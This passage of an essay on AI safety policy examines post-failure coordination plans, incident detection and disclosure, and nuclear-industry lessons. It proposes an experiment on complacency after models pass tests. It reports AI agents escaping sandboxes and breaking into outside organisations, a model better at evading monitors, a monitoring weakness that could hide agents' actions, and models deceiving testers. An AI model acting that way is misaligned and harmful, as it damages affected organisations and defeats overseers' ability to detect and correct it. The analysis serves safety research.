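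### Plans for when prevention fails

People who trust a barrier have little reason to plan for its failure. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention, through evaluations and conditions for release, and neglect how different organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. The policies say what should trigger stronger safeguards within a company, but they handle each type of hazard separately and lack clear plans for cases that involve more than one.

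One example is a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures. Another is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is. In such a crisis, the developer, the cloud company and the government might be discussing the problem together for the first time.

Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. A public authority would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts and test them in regular exercises. Companies might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

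The proposal has some of the same weaknesses as a design basis. Mengesha admits that the scenarios could be too narrow and that organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. An exercise helps only if its organisers are willing to include awkward combinations of events, unlike the Japanese officials who replaced an earthquake with heavy snow in theirs.

Mengesha explains the neglect in terms of incentives. Preparing for failure benefits everyone, but the company that does it bears the cost, so each company does less than would be best for society. Managers could fully understand the danger and still underinvest. Finding that companies spend little on emergency plans would therefore not show that good test results had made anyone careless.

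### How long it takes to notice and tell others

OpenAI's figures suggest that it can now notice some escapes quickly. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September escape, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

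The September case is more convincing than the replay, because in the replay OpenAI already knew there was something to find. Outsiders also can't easily check how much the system misses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

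AI developers have taken much longer to tell outsiders. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI began a review in July and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An AI system also broke into an Australian government healthcare website, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

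The delay matters because the victims also need to respond. A developer can stop its agent, but it cannot change another organisation's stolen passwords or tell patients that somebody has seen their records. If a developer notices a breach in 15 minutes but reports it after four months, the affected organisation may remain exposed for nearly all of that time.

### When small failures teach

The nuclear industry has had too few severe accidents to learn from those alone. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to improve safety and share experience between plants. They had a selfish reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could reduce public support for all of them. Live Science cites polls in which support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. A body like INPO might have helped before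 1979, when the lesson from Davis-Besse did not reach other operators.

In the Live Science essay, the management researcher Akhil Bhardwaj says he thinks AI companies are hostages of one another in the same way. He suggests they form a body through which to evaluate each other's models before release, share safety information securely and submit to independent compliance audits. He concedes that the body could become a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and that it would work only if backed by public authority. AI companies would also have more to hide from their rivals than neighbouring electricity utilities do.

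AI developers already have plenty of small incidents to study, but nobody records them consistently. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists OpenAI's precautionary pause (*OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*, 2026), while Google's three break-ins went undisclosed for about four months. Anyone who compared companies by counting entries could conclude that a company is more dangerous when it is only more open. Nuclear regulators have a standard international scale for classifying events, which Mengesha considers useful because people don't have to argue about terms during a crisis.

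Small failures also have to be visible. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre immediately but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. Emergency equipment is especially prone to hidden failures because people seldom use it.

The essay warns that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Suppose a model deceives its testers in a simulated situation, and the developer trains it until it passes. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test or deceive more skilfully. If it has not become more honest, the problem remains but the developer can no longer detect it with that test. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitors in some tests is worrying because it could also make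 future failures harder to see.

People learn little from even a visible failure if they look only at how much harm it did. OpenAI's first repair after the Hugging Face incident reduced the number of connections to the internet, but in September another model escaped through a configuration error. The company learned more once it treated the two escapes as examples of one general weakness, and it then stopped relying on connections that were supposed to be safe.

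People can also draw the opposite conclusion from a series of harmless incidents. Suppose a company's agents have escaped 80 times without causing serious harm, and each escape has the same independent probability p of causing it. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 3.7%

The record is therefore compatible with about one serious accident in every 27 escapes. At that rate, the company could expect about three serious accidents if 80 more escapes happened the following year. The calculation assumes that future escapes will be like past ones, which is optimistic when each new model is better at exploiting security flaws.

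Managers who see only the 80 harmless outcomes may start to treat escapes as a normal part of testing. Stopping work after each one is expensive, and every harmless case makes the expense harder to justify. An organisation can resist this by deciding in advance which events require a pause, whatever damage they do. OpenAI's September pause is a good sign, since the company stopped training after an agent had merely contacted an outside chatbot.

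### How to measure complacency

All this evidence is indirect. Mengesha identifies a gap in policies but does not test whether good results caused it. Barrett and colleagues propose ways to assess what decision makers understand, but do not measure whether passing a test changes what they pay attention to. The fall in the AEC's spending on nuclear safety research is suggestive, but it had other causes too.

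A good study would have to distinguish complacency from a sensible change of priorities. Suppose a safety team spends 60 hours on biological weapons risks and 40 on untested hazards. After a model passes a good biology test, the team might reasonably cut its biological weapons work to 30 hours and spend 70 on untested hazards. If it instead spends 30 hours on each and moves the other 40 to product work, it gives less attention to untested hazards even though the test provided no information about them. The study should therefore measure effort on untested hazards, since total safety effort could fall for good reasons.

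Researchers could begin by giving safety engineers the same file about a fictional model and asking them to plan the next month's work. The file would include an ambiguous warning about a hazard that the tests did not cover. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that the model had passed its dangerous-capability evaluations, and the other half would read that the results were not ready. The researchers would compare how many in each group followed up the warning and how much time they gave to unlisted hazards.

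If 60% of the comparison group followed up the warning, and a pass reduced this to 45%, the number of people needed in each group would be about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

With 340 participants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding that many suitable people would be difficult but possible, and easier if the researchers included engineers from aviation or nuclear power. A third group could read the same good result with a clear statement of the test's limits. If that group followed up on the warning as often as the comparison group, better-worded system cards might prevent much of the problem.

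An experiment with a fictional model cannot reproduce the pressure to release a real one. To study teams under that pressure, researchers would need company records of how staff time and computing budgets changed in the weeks after each model passed its tests. They could compare these teams with others in the same company whose models were still waiting for results, so that an alarming incident would affect both groups. They would also record how long each team took to respond to outside warnings.

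Outside researchers could now plausibly get the access this study would need. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies. Records from before the study would be particularly valuable, because staff may be more attentive when they know someone is measuring their attention.
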